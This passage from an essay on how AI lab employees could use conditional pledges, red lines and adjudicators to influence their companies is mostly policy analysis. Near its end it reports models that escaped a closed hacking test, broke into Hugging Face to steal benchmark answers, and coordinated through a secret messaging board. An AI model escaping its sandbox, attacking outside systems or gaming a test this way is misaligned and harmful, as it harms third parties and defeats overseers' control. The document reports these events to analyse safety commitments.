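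Some of Coxon's colleagues backed him publicly in strong terms. Nolan quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, as saying that the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade is above 10%. Hubinger added that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Common Dreams reported that he considered the risk from present models low and was worried about AI systems building ever better versions of themselves. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, wrote that more senior employees were more concerned. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also wrote that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". According to paddo, Amodei then published a plan to keep building.

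All three stayed. Their agreement made the warning harder to dismiss as one young researcher's opinion, but it put no pressure on Anthropic, whose chief executive was among those who agreed. Senator Bernie Sanders also agreed with Coxon and promised a bill to pause AI development. He had already been calling for AI regulation, so it is unclear how much the resignation influenced him.

Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, left the same year after trying to use someone else's possible resignation to pressure the company. *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026) describes a campaign to stop Google from giving the Pentagon its Gemini models without firm limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Turner judged that Google would not care if 100 research engineers quit, but that losing ten people who were hard to replace, or perhaps just one, might be enough, because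 AI teams depend on a few such people. The obvious candidate was Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and a co-leader of Gemini, who had signed a public pledge in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons.

About 250 colleagues signed Turner's petition asking Dean to act. Several senior employees also signalled that if Dean took a firm stand with Google's chief executive, they would too. This was an informal conditional pledge that depended on one person's decision. Turner spent vacation days writing 25 pages of contract terms that Dean could demand as a condition of staying.

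Google signed the deal in April 2026 on terms that Turner describes as non-binding. Turner quit without another job lined up, and knew of only one other person who had left over the deal. Dean had also left by early August, though no public evidence links his departure to the Pentagon.

Turner infers from the weak terms that Dean never threatened to resign. But Dean may have made the threat and Google may have signed anyway. Nobody has tested Turner's estimate that ten stars matter more than 100 engineers. If it is right, a mass resignation of ordinary researchers would hurt them a lot and Google fairly little.

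### The OpenAI letter of November 2023

The main objection to pledging to resign is that employees lose their bargaining power inside the company when they leave. Coxon and Turner had both used up theirs by the time the public heard from them. The employer wants its employees to stay, but once they leave, they have nothing more to offer or withhold. The people who remain are also less worried on average. The usual reply is that a threat to resign can succeed without anyone resigning, provided the employer believes it.

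OpenAI's staff made such a threat in November 2023. On Friday the 17th, the board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. Greg Brockman, the president, quit that evening. Talks over the weekend failed to bring Altman back. Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor, then announced that the two men would join it to run a new subsidiary.

On Monday, employees published a letter to the board, quoted in Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves*. The signers said they "may choose to resign from OpenAI" and join the subsidiary. Microsoft had assured them that there were jobs there for all OpenAI employees. They said they would make the move "imminently" unless the board appointed two new lead independent directors and reinstated Altman and Brockman, and every current director then resigned. They suggested Bret Taylor and Will Hurd as the new directors.

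The letter had nearly 500 signatures when Neowin reported on it. The count passed 700 the same day, according to the South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*. By the end of Monday, 747 of 770 employees (97%) had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). One was Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who as a director had helped remove Altman three days earlier.

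Altman returned five days after his dismissal, most of the old board left, and the mass resignation never took place. By the end of the month, Taylor (2023) was writing to staff as the new chair.

A mass move to Microsoft may never have been likely. A former employee called the plan "sort of a bluff that ultimately worked", in a Business Insider interview quoted by DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip*. Wccftech, drawing on the same reporting, adds that most employees did not want to work for Microsoft and that some felt pressure to sign. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Why did OpenAI employees sign* suggested that if Altman came back, anyone missing from a public list of nearly the whole company would look like his opponent. The commenter had no inside knowledge, but this incentive to sign is easy to see, and it grew with every signature.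 So the 97% who signed is a poor estimate of how many would have left, especially as they said only that they "may" leave.

Unlike an assurance contract, the letter did not need a minimum number of signers to take effect. Its trigger was the board's refusal to meet the demands. Anyone could check whether the board had refused, so the signers needed no adjudicator. People could also see from the rising public count of signatures that they would not be acting alone.

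Staff who threatened to resign over safety would be in a much weaker position than OpenAI's employees, who risked only a change of employer because Microsoft had offered them jobs. A rival lab might well hire people who resigned over safety, but if they did the same work there, the pledge would have achieved little. OpenAI's employees also signed to protect their equity. Fortune (2023) reported that investors had been about to buy their shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion, and that the sale was almost certain to fall through unless Altman returned. Staff who resigned over safety would be giving up their equity.

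The signers also had powerful allies. Mira Murati, whom the board had first chosen to replace Altman, signed the letter, and the investors wanted the same outcome. Employees who demanded that a lab delay its next model would probably face opposition from both executives and investors. The events at OpenAI are good evidence that staff can help management and investors defeat a board, but much weaker evidence that staff could defeat management and investors.

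### When a threat is enough

A simple comparison gives the conditions under which a lab should give in. Let L be what a walkout would cost the lab, D what it would cost to meet the demand, and p the lab's estimate of the probability that the signers will really leave. The lab does better to give in if:

p × L > D

Suppose 20 leading researchers threaten to quit unless their lab drops a project. Losing them would cost the lab $2 billion in delays, and dropping the project would cost $500 million. The lab should give in if it thinks the chance of a walkout is above 25%. At OpenAI, a walkout would have cost close to the value of the whole company, while the demand was for a change of directors and chief executive that most of the staff and investors wanted anyway. The threat was therefore too dangerous to ignore, even if it was probably a bluff. A demand that would cost the lab billions needs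 a much more believable threat.

The lab's third option is to pay people to stay. Turner worried that Google could break a coalition by offering its more senior members retention bonuses of $15 million each. If a few accepted, the others would doubt that leaving could change anything, and would stay too. In the example, paying all 20 researchers would cost $300 million, which is less than the cost of dropping the project. Paying five would cost $75 million and might be enough. A coalition of several hundred would cost more to buy off, but if Turner is right about who matters, most of its members have less leverage.

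The reply about credible threats also assumes that the lab can do something to prevent the walkout. Under the $500 contract it couldn't, because everyone who signed would have had to quit once enough engineers had signed, whatever their employers did next. The contract was therefore a plan to leave rather than a threat. The same is true of the proposal for N employees to stop work for K months, although a lab that saw the totals rising might offer concessions to persuade people to withdraw. A red-line agreement works as a threat because the lab can avoid the resignations by not crossing the line.

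If the lab crosses the line anyway, signers who resign lose their leverage. Turner argues that those who stay make their next commitment less credible to everyone they negotiate with. Each time signers stay, p in the formula falls. This is a reason to pledge a less drastic action that people are more likely to carry out.

### Refusing one project

Early in 2018, nine engineers in Google's cloud division refused to build a security feature called an air gap, which keeps computers that hold sensitive data off other networks. Google needed it to compete for sensitive military contracts. In June, Bloomberg reported that a senior executive had agreed to postpone the feature, though another of its sources said only that the group had reduced the feature's scope.

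The refusal encouraged a larger protest against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract that used AI to analyse drone footage. According to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*, about 4,000 employees signed a petition, several resigned, and Google abandoned the project. Google then adopted principles that ruled out AI for weapons, and Turner says these principles led the company to drop a bid for a $10 billion contract.

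Nine people could hold up the feature because their managers had asked them specifically to build it. They didn't have to quit, and they didn't need thousands of colleagues to act at the same time. Because there were also a petition and resignations, it is impossible to say how much of what followed was due to the nine.

In February 2025 Google removed the ban on weapons work from its principles, and the following year it signed the deal that Turner had opposed. By then, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had agreed to similar terms, according to Fortune (2026). The 2018 protests still had some effect on Google's business eight years later. The New York Times reported in March 2026, in a passage that Turner quotes, that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped a military contract after employees protested.

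Refusing a project works best when the objectionable work is separate from the rest of the job. An engineer can decline to build an air gap and spend the week on something harmless, but a pretraining researcher who thinks the next model is too dangerous to build can't do this, because building that model is the whole job. Deals like the Pentagon's also make refusal harder. Turner points out that Google will not learn what the military does with Gemini, so engineers can't tell which of their improvements will end up in a weapon.

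Employees can still single out some work at AI labs to refuse. In a post quoted by Fortune, Turner complained that Google had committed to modifying its safety filters for the government. An engineer could refuse to make those changes. Staff could also refuse to work on automating AI research, which worries Hubinger most. A pledge would have to name the project precisely, or the lab could move the same work to a team with another name.

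A conditional pledge can make refusal safer. If one engineer refuses alone, a manager can transfer them and give the task to someone else. But if, for example, ten engineers can do the task and all of them have pledged to refuse it once eight have signed, the manager has no obvious replacement. The engineers are also few enough to talk to each other, which helped groups in the experiments on shared payments.

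### Speaking out together

In June 2024, eleven current and former employees of OpenAI and two people from Google DeepMind published an open letter, "Right to Warn". They wrote that confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing concerns about the risks of AI. They asked companies to give up agreements that forbid criticism about risks, to provide an anonymous way to report concerns, and not to retaliate against people who went public after other channels had failed.

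Critics found little in the letter about actual wrongdoing. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* identified one specific complaint in the press coverage, that Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing. Microsoft denied this. The signers could answer that the agreements they were protesting stopped them from saying more.

OpenAI changed some of its practices, but not entirely because of the letter. Platformer reported the same day that the company had already promised to remove some of the harsher language from its agreements after a Vox article the month before. It had also created an anonymous hotline. In October 2024 OpenAI published its policy on how employees can raise concerns. A 2025 California law went further. It protects employees of frontier developers who work on safety risks from retaliation if they report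 a catastrophic danger, and it requires large developers to provide an anonymous reporting channel. These changes made it easier for employees to speak out, but none required a company to slow development, which would have been a much larger concession.

A statement can do more damage if it reaches someone the lab wants to do business with. In March 2026, Dean and other AI researchers at Google and OpenAI signed a brief supporting Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon. Eighteen of the signers worked at Google DeepMind, and Turner had recruited eight of them. The New York Times reported that the brief added to some officials' fears that Google might back out of a deal later. Turner believes the brief contributed to the Pentagon's hesitation, and the timing fits, but Google signed a deal with the Pentagon seven weeks later.

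Most statements, like the large employee letters of 2026, are little evidence of what else their signers would do. But people who speak out keep their jobs and can still refuse projects, stop work or resign later, so a statement is a natural first step in a pledge.

### Graduated pledges

A graduated pledge has several thresholds, each with its own action. A low threshold triggers a joint statement, and a higher one triggers a more demanding action. Each signer chooses the most demanding action they are prepared to take, and also counts towards the less demanding ones.

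Imagine a lab with 1,000 researchers and a pledge with three steps. The figures for March and June are invented.

| Action | Signers needed | Willing in March | Willing in June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a joint statement | 50 | 70 | 260 |
| Refuse to work on automating AI research | 150 | 40 | 170 |
| Stop work on new models for a month | 300 | 20 | 90 |

In March, only the statement goes ahead. Other researchers learn that 70 colleagues share their concerns, and some who hadn't wanted to act alone decide to sign. By June, enough people are willing to refuse the automation work, so that step takes effect too. The stoppage doesn't take effect, so nobody has to stop work. If the organisers had offered only a stoppage, they would have had 20 signatures in March and no reason for anyone else to join.

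The early steps also test whether signers keep their word, and a pledge to resign has no such steps. If all 170 people refuse the work in June, the lab has good reason to expect that they would also carry out the stoppage, so p rises. If only 60 do, the organisers learn this before anyone has given up a month's pay.

Organisers could keep the threat useful by telling the lab in advance what would prevent the next step. They might give the lab 60 days after the statement to accept outside review of its automated research, and signers would start refusing projects only if it declined. The lab would then have a reason to negotiate at each stage, and the signers would still have labour to withhold.

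A month-long stoppage is a better final step than resignation for people who want to stay and influence the lab. They give up less, so the lab is more likely to believe that they will do it, and they can repeat it. But a lab that knows everyone will be back in four weeks may wait, particularly if a training run can continue without most of them. Staff at a frontier lab have not yet tried a month-long stoppage, though DeepMind employees in Britain have threatened "research strikes".

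Graduated pledges are risky for the first people to sign. If their names appear on the first statement, managers know whom to transfer, promote or pay before the pledge reaches its second threshold. The organisers could publish only the text and a verified count at first, but an anonymous statement carries less weight. People paid attention to Hubinger and Marks partly because they were senior and gave their names.

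A lab could also concede just enough at each stage to keep the number of signatories below the next threshold. Employees who wanted outside review of automated research might consider that a success, but those who signed because they wanted the lab to stop would lose some of the colleagues they needed with each concession.

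## Writing a red line and deciding when it has been crossed

Employees who have agreed on a pledged action can still disagree about whether the time for it has come. One signer may think the lab crossed the red line in spring, while another thinks it only came close. A usable red line settles as much of this as possible in advance. It needs four parts:

- an event that people can observe, rather than a motive or an attitude
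- a named source of evidence, such as a particular published document
- a date or period, so that signers know when the promise starts and ends
- a decision rule, which fixes who decides, by what majority and how soon.

AI companies have written promises of this kind about their own models. A primer from the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy research institute, calls them if-then commitments. If a model has capability X, the company must have protections Y in place, and it will delay development or release if it needs more time to prepare them. The "if", or tripwire, in the primer's main example is a model that could coach a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The company must then ensure that even determined users reliably fail to get such advice, and that terrorists are very unlikely to be able to steal the model.

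People can agree on such a commitment even if they disagree about when the dangerous capability will arrive. Someone who thinks it will arrive next year expects protections soon, while someone who thinks it is 30 years away is agreeing to little more than regular tests. Similarly, employees who trust their lab can sign a red-line pledge because they don't expect the lab to cross the line.

Testing whether a model has reached the tripwire is harder. Nobody can give novices a model and ask them to build and release a real weapon, so developers use easier tasks, such as questions about biology. A model that does badly on these is probably safe, but one that does well isn't necessarily dangerous. The primer therefore proposes a buffer, so that the company acts when tests suggest a model is near the tripwire, without waiting for proof that it has reached it.

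### From "racing" to a testable line

An OpenAI employee might want to promise to stop work "if my company starts racing", but colleagues could take "racing" to mean frequent releases, a huge funding round or less safety testing. Whether a company is racing also depends partly on its motives, which nobody can observe, so the first step is to find something observable that a racing company would do.

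OpenAI's safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), contains a good candidate for a red line. It sets two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical, and describes the safeguards each requires. OpenAI says it could lower those safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones, and it promises to acknowledge publicly that it is doing so. A pledge could use that acknowledgment as its trigger, since a company is unlikely to say much more openly that it has started to race.

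The employee can then add the missing parts one at a time.

| Step | Wording | What signers could still dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Vague version | My company starts racing | What racing means |
| Add an event | OpenAI lowers the safeguards it requires for High or Critical models because a rival has released one with weaker safeguards | How anyone would find out |
| Add evidence | The same, as shown by an OpenAI announcement or a model's system card | How long the promise lasts |
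| Add a period | The same, between 1 January and 31 December 2027 | Who decides if the documents are unclear |
| Add a decision rule | The same, if two of three named panel members confirm it within 21 days of a signer's request | Whether the panel got it right |

A system card is the document in which a lab describes how it tested a new model.

The finished line is much narrower than the original worry. It would miss a lab that halved its testing time, or one that lowered its safeguards and told nobody. Signers can cover the first case by writing a second line about testing time, which is safer than making the first line vaguer. For the second case, they could agree that if OpenAI didn't tell the panel within 14 days whether it had lowered its safeguards, the panel would assume that it had. Signers might then stop work over something that never happened, so this rule suits a mild pledged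 action better than a mass resignation.

### Too early or too late

The writer who proposed resigning at a red line could not name an event that was both grave enough and early enough. Invented figures for a lab of 1,000 researchers illustrate the difficulty. The last column is the product of the two before it and roughly measures how useful each line would be.

| Event | Researchers who would stop work | Chance that stopping still helps | Product |
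|---|---|---|---|
| The lab publishes a safety report two months late | 20 | 90% | 18 |
| The lab keeps training a model that its own safety group wanted to halt | 250 | 60% | 150 |
| One of the lab's models kills people | 700 | 10% | 70 |

Hardly anyone will give up unvested equity over a late report. Most people might give it up after a disaster, but by then other labs may have similar models, or the harm may be irreversible. A red line between these two extremes works best, although outsiders rarely see the facts needed to tell whether it has been crossed.

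OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement shows how late a red line for a severe risk can come. A model can reach it by producing a generational improvement, like the one from OpenAI's o1 to its o3, in a fifth of the time this took in 2024. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example, and the model must sustain that pace for several months. If "several" means three, the lab will have built about three new generations before anyone can confirm that the model has reached the Critical level. OpenAI calls this a lagging indicator and also offers a leading one, a "superhuman research-scientist agent". That would come sooner, but people could argue for months about whether a given system was one.

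Signers can add their own buffer by acting earlier. They could act when a lab first reports that a model matches its median researcher on a named test, rather than waiting for a superhuman research agent. They can also match the action to the event, as in a graduated pledge, so that a late report leads to a joint statement and only the more serious events lead to a stoppage. Deadlines help too, because they make inaction observable. A lab's "neglect" of outside review has no identifiable date, so the pledge could instead require the lab to publish a review by 30 June, which anyone can check.

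### Drift and narrow readings

A lab may never do anything that feels like crossing a line. Suppose it tests each new model for 20 weeks before release, and cuts the period by a tenth each time. The next five models get 18, 16.2, 14.6, 13.1 and 11.8 weeks. A pledge to act if the lab "sharply reduces" testing would probably never take effect, because employees would compare each period with the previous one and see only a small cut. A pledge to act if testing falls below 12 weeks would take effect at the fifth cut.

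The use of AI in AI research is also increasing gradually. Labs already use models to write code and run tests, so there would be no obvious date on which a red line at "AI does the research" was crossed. Requiring a human in the loop may not help much, since a person who approves every suggestion without reading it would still meet the requirement.

An employer that has read the pledge can also stop just short of the line. If the line is 12 weeks, a lab could start counting while the model is still in training, unless the pledge says when the count begins. OpenAI had a similar dispute with a critic in February 2026, although no pledge was involved. Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards against misalignment (a model acting against its developers' intentions) that OpenAI's framework required. The model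 was the first to reach High for cybersecurity.

OpenAI answered that it needed these safeguards only when High cyber capability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to operate alone for long periods. The company said the model had not shown this autonomy, according to Nolan (2026) in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...*. The framework does contain the phrase "in conjunction with", but in the table column that describes the risk. The column that lists the required safeguards has no such condition. The Midas Project therefore read the requirement more accurately, though OpenAI's account of its purpose was plausible. Pledge drafters can avoid this kind of dispute by putting every condition in the same sentence as the duty.

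A narrow reading has become riskier for companies since a California law took effect in January 2026. The law requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks and forbids misleading statements about compliance.

### When companies revise their own lines

A pledge that refers to a company's policy may lose its force if the company rewrites the policy. In February 2025, Google replaced the weapons ban in its AI principles with promises of human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law. If employees had pledged to act "if Google breaks its AI principles", they would have had little basis for saying that it had when it signed the Pentagon deal that led Alex Turner to resign in April 2026. A pledge to act "if Google removes the weapons clause" would have taken effect 14 months before the deal.

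Anthropic made its best-known promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy. As the Carnegie Endowment described it in 2024, the company would pause development and deployment as needed to ensure its protections kept up with its models' capabilities. The third version of the policy, published in February 2026, dropped the promise to pause regardless of what rivals did. This version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry.

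OpenAI has also changed its framework. The 2023 version let it release a model only if the risk after safeguards was "medium" or lower, and continue developing it only if the risk was "high" or lower. The 2025 version removed the medium level and allows OpenAI to release a High model once it judges that safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. The policy's wording is stricter than that. OpenAI may lower its safeguards only if this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must still protect the public better than the rival does. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company announced another rewrite in August 2026 because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical level.

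Other promises are flexible as first written. In 2024 Google DeepMind wrote that if a model reached a warning level before protections were ready, it would put further work on hold "or implement additional protocols". By choosing the second option, it could continue the work without breaking or revising the promise.

Signers wouldn't want to walk out because their lab had revised its policy to be stricter. The pledge can deal with most of this problem by stating that the policy text of a given date applies, whatever later versions allow, and that a revision counts as crossing the line if it permits something the earlier text forbade. People can compare two public documents without confidential information, although the comparison isn't always simple. For instance, when OpenAI replaced a risk score with a judgement about whether safeguards were sufficient, it became hard to tell exactly how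 much more the new policy allowed.

### OpenAI's Critical line in July 2026

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that two OpenAI models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had just released, and the other was a stronger prototype used for research. OpenAI was testing their hacking skills in a closed environment when they got out and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test.

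OpenAI's framework requires it to "halt further development" of a model that reaches Critical until it has specified the safeguards the model needs. Three outside experts told Nolan that an unreleased model might already have reached that level. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI said it looked "awfully like" the model met the definition, and asked whether OpenAI disagreed. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if this was not Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, thought "a plain reading" put the models over the threshold, but said the wording left room for dispute. OpenAI didn't answer the question. A spokesperson said the company was doing a thorough review and would publish a technical report.

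A model can reach Critical for cybersecurity in either of two ways. The table breaks both definitions into parts.

| Part of the definition | What the public knew in July | What an adjudicator would still need |
|---|---|---|
| **First route:** working exploits for unknown flaws "of all severity levels" | The models had found and used some unknown flaws | A full list of the flaws and their severity |
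| In "many hardened real-world critical systems" | They had got through OpenAI's test environment and into Hugging Face | Which systems they broke into, and how well defended each was |
| "Without human intervention" | They had apparently worked alone for days | Logs of everything staff did during the test |
| **Second route:** a novel attack strategy, carried out from start to finish | They had escaped and then attacked another company | The logs, and a comparison with known attacks |
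| Against "hardened targets" | The target was Hugging Face's production systems | Hugging Face's account of its own defences |
| "Given only a high level desired goal" | Their task was to solve a hacking benchmark | The exact instructions |

Johnston questioned how severe the flaws were, which matters only for the first route. The second has no severity requirement and gives the experts a stronger case, because the models chose Hugging Face as a target themselves. OpenAI's framework calls for testing with versions that hardly ever refuse, so the fact that OpenAI had reduced the models' tendency to refuse hacking tasks doesn't weaken this case. A better objection is that the framework rates models one at a time. Two models took part, and Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) describes agents working together through a secret messaging board.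 An adjudicator would have to establish what each model could have done without the other.

OpenAI's later statements answered part of Calvin's question. In an update on 28 July, it promised to take its findings to its internal Safety Advisory Group and a board committee under the framework. On 7 August, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol as High and could not rule out Critical for Astra, a forthcoming model that had played no part in the break-in. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra was Critical and called it the "first model we are designating at this level". OpenAI had therefore not given the July prototype that rating.

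The evidence about Astra also indicates what OpenAI considers sufficient. In expert-led tests, Astra broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the underlying computer. It also took full control of a hardened operating system by combining several flaws. An adjudicator would want to know whether OpenAI had run the same tests on the prototype, and what the Safety Advisory Group had concluded.

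Even if the prototype was Critical, OpenAI may have kept its promise. It deactivated the prototype and restricted researchers' access to it. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company also paused reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It held back its largest planned run for longer, restarting it on 28 August. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) noted that this could be the first time a frontier lab had committed to slowing work on one of its own models over cyber risks.

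Some training of Astra continued under tighter controls during August, when OpenAI thought the model might be Critical but had not yet said so. Under a strict reading, the duty to halt begins when a model reaches Critical and ends when OpenAI has "specified" the safeguards, though a separate rule also requires sufficient safeguards during development. By the time OpenAI announced the designation, it had also judged the safeguards sufficient for release. To prove a breach, a signer would need internal company information about when OpenAI first had enough evidence, when it finished writing the standards, and which runs continued in between.

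Some insiders could have judged the danger much sooner than the public. An OpenAI team noticed in late May that models in testing were reaching the open internet, and an alert in June did not stop the evaluation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. If employees had drawn a line at "a model in testing reaches the internet without permission", OpenAI would have crossed it about eight weeks before its public disclosure. No one outside OpenAI was yet known to have been harmed, so probably few employees would have resigned, but some might well have signed a statement or refused to run the test again.

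### What ambiguity costs

Suppose 400 people have pledged to stop work if their lab crosses a red line, and the stoppage will achieve something only if at least 300 take part. Then something happens that may or may not cross the line. Each signer decides alone, and has a 60% chance of concluding that the lab has crossed it. If these judgements are independent, about 240 people will stop, and the chance of reaching 300 is less than one in a billion.

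| Chance that each signer sees a crossing | Average number who stop | Chance that at least 300 stop |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 240 | Less than one in a billion |
| 70% | 280 | About 2% |
| 75% | 300 | About 52% |
| 80% | 320 | More than 99% |

Individual differences largely cancel out in a group this size, so the number who stop stays close to the average. Clearer wording that raised the figure from 70% to 80% would change the outcome from almost certain failure to almost certain success.

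Real signers read the same news and talk to each other, so their judgements would not be independent. If their judgements were perfectly correlated, all 400 would reach the same conclusion, and there would be a 60% chance that everyone stopped. A single adjudicator whose ruling everyone accepts has the same effect. A public ruling also matters to signers who are already certain that the lab has crossed the line, because they may stay at work if they expect only 240 colleagues to stop. The ruling gives signers common knowledge that it is time to stop.

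Signers could also hold a vote and agree to follow the majority. If each has a 60% chance of voting yes, a majority of the 400 will almost certainly vote yes. The stoppage then has 240 willing participants and needs 60 of the 160 who voted no. They will find it harder to act than the rest, because they must give something up over an event they don't think was serious enough.

### Who decides

| Adjudicator | Access to confidential facts | Likely bias | Delay |
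|---|---|---|---|
| **Each signer alone** | Whatever their own job lets them see | Reasons to avoid a costly duty | None, but people act at different times |
| **A vote of signers** | Good if well-informed signers can tell the others | The same reasons, shared by many | Days or weeks |
| **A named panel** | Poor unless the lab or its staff cooperate | Depends on who picks and pays the members | Weeks |
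| **An expert under contract** | Good if the lab has agreed to it | A wish to keep the lab as a client | Weeks or months |
| **An automatic trigger from public documents** | None | None in the rule, but the lab writes the documents | None after publication |

Signers who judge for themselves have a conflict of interest. Someone with $1 million in unvested equity can keep it by deciding that the event was not quite what the pledge meant. Voting doesn't remove that bias, but it lets signers who know more persuade the others. Any employee may be able to get some of the facts. OpenAI's framework lets staff request a summary of a model's test results and of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, except for highly sensitive details. A pledge could name this summary as its source of evidence, but a signer who passed it to outsiders might break a confidentiality agreement.

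A panel has less to gain or lose, and signers can choose how cautious it is. Suppose three members each have an 80% chance of recognising a real crossing, and a 20% chance of seeing one where there was none. If their errors are independent and two votes are enough, the panel recognises 90% of real crossings and raises a false alarm in 10% of other cases. If the vote must be unanimous, false alarms fall below 1%, but the panel misses almost half of the real crossings. A majority is probably the better rule for a joint statement, which does little harm if the panel is wrong, but signers may prefer unanimity for resignations.

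Panel members should come from outside the lab, because an employer can reorganise its own staff. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its catastrophic-risk assessment team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. Signers of a pledge that relied on the team's findings would have been left arguing about whether the team still existed.

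Another model comes from commercial contracts, which may let an independent expert settle a technical disagreement between two companies, such as the value of a business that one is buying from the other. Both companies must accept the expert's answer, and the expert can see the books because both agreed to open them. A pledge among employees doesn't bind their employer, so an expert appointed by the signers could ask the lab for test logs but couldn't compel it to provide them.

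Labs sometimes give outside assessors access. OpenAI asked METR, a group that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to examine the Hugging Face incident, but only the events between 7 and 13 July. The warnings in May and June fell outside that period, so signers could not have used the resulting 91-page analysis to judge whether managers had ignored earlier signs. In November 2026 OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that METR and three other organisations would evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. The protocols for these assessments cover disputes, conflicts of interest, discussions with employees and publication. Signers could name a published finding by one of these assessors as their evidence, so they would not need secret access of their own.

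An automatic trigger is the fastest kind and the hardest to dispute. The trigger "OpenAI designates a model as Critical" would have taken effect on 1 September 2026 without a panel. But the lab decides what it publishes and when. A trigger based on system cards would have missed the July prototype, because OpenAI never intended to release it and so had no reason to publish a card.

New laws are adding to the documents that signers can use. In May OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework that explains how its safety practices meet rules in California and the European Union. In September OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that a developer should need structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. If labs had to publish a summary of that documentation each time, signers could use "the lab continued a run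 without publishing a summary" as a red line. They could check the publication dates themselves, but would still need someone inside the lab to confirm that the run existed.

Signers can combine these methods, using an automatic trigger where a public document settles the matter and a panel where none does. They also need a rule for cases in which the panel can't get the facts. Counting an undecided case as "not crossed" rewards the lab for withholding evidence, but counting it as "crossed" means people may lose their jobs over a rumour. As a compromise, an undecided case could trigger only a joint statement in which signers name the documents the lab has refused to show.

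## Setting the threshold and deciding who counts

Signers who agree on a red line and an action still have to decide how many of them must join before anyone has to act. Organisers have to choose this threshold together with the participant pool, the people whose signatures count towards it, because 200 salespeople would affect a lab very differently from 200 researchers who train the next model.

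### Four ways to count

A hypothetical lab has 5,000 employees, including about 1,000 researchers, 100 of whom work on pretraining. A pledge is signed by 12 pretraining researchers, 138 other researchers and 150 employees in other jobs, for a total of 300. Whether it takes effect depends on how the organisers count signatures.

| Type of threshold | Example | Result with these 300 signers | Main weakness |
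|---|---|---|---|
| **Head count** | 250 employees | Met | Means less as the lab grows |
| **Share of staff** | 10% of employees | Missed, at 6% | Organisers need to know the lab's size |
| **Share of a critical group** | 20% of pretraining researchers | Missed, at 12% | Someone has to decide who belongs |
| **Weighted count** | 500 points, with 10 for a pretraining researcher, 2 for any other researcher and 1 for anyone else | Met, with 546 points | Signers have to agree on the weights |

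A head count is the easiest threshold to check, but a fixed number represents a smaller share of staff as a lab grows. OpenAI had 770 employees in November 2023, when 500 signatures would have represented 65% of them. By July 2026, 10,473 people on LinkedIn listed OpenAI as their employer, according to figures from Andrew Trask in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, and 500 signatures would have represented less than 5% of them.

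A threshold set as a share of staff adjusts for growth. US labour law uses one when it requires signatures from 30% of a workplace before a union election. However, organisers may not know how many people the lab employs, while the employer does. Hiring also increases the number of signatures needed. If 20% of 1,000 researchers must sign, another 250 hires raise that number from 200 to 250. A pledge can avoid this increase by using the lab's size on a stated date.

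Counting only a critical group makes sense if Alex Turner is right that ten people who are hard to replace have more leverage than 100 engineers. Weighting signatures is meant to reflect both numbers and importance, but signers would have to agree that one colleague should count as much as ten others. Setting two minimums, such as 250 employees including at least 20 pretraining researchers, would achieve much the same result with less argument.

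### "Pacing the Frontier"

The best evidence on how many lab employees will sign something is *Pacing the Frontier*, the letter of 28 July 2026. It says that AI could greatly improve the world but that this "is not guaranteed". It warns that companies may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could outpace people's ability to understand or control the results. It adds that society may need to buy time, but that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. It ends by asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing.

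Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, organised the letter, according to the technology site Notebookcheck. Axios reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters his company had helped shape the wording. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it. For most signers, then, signing was not a protest against their employer.

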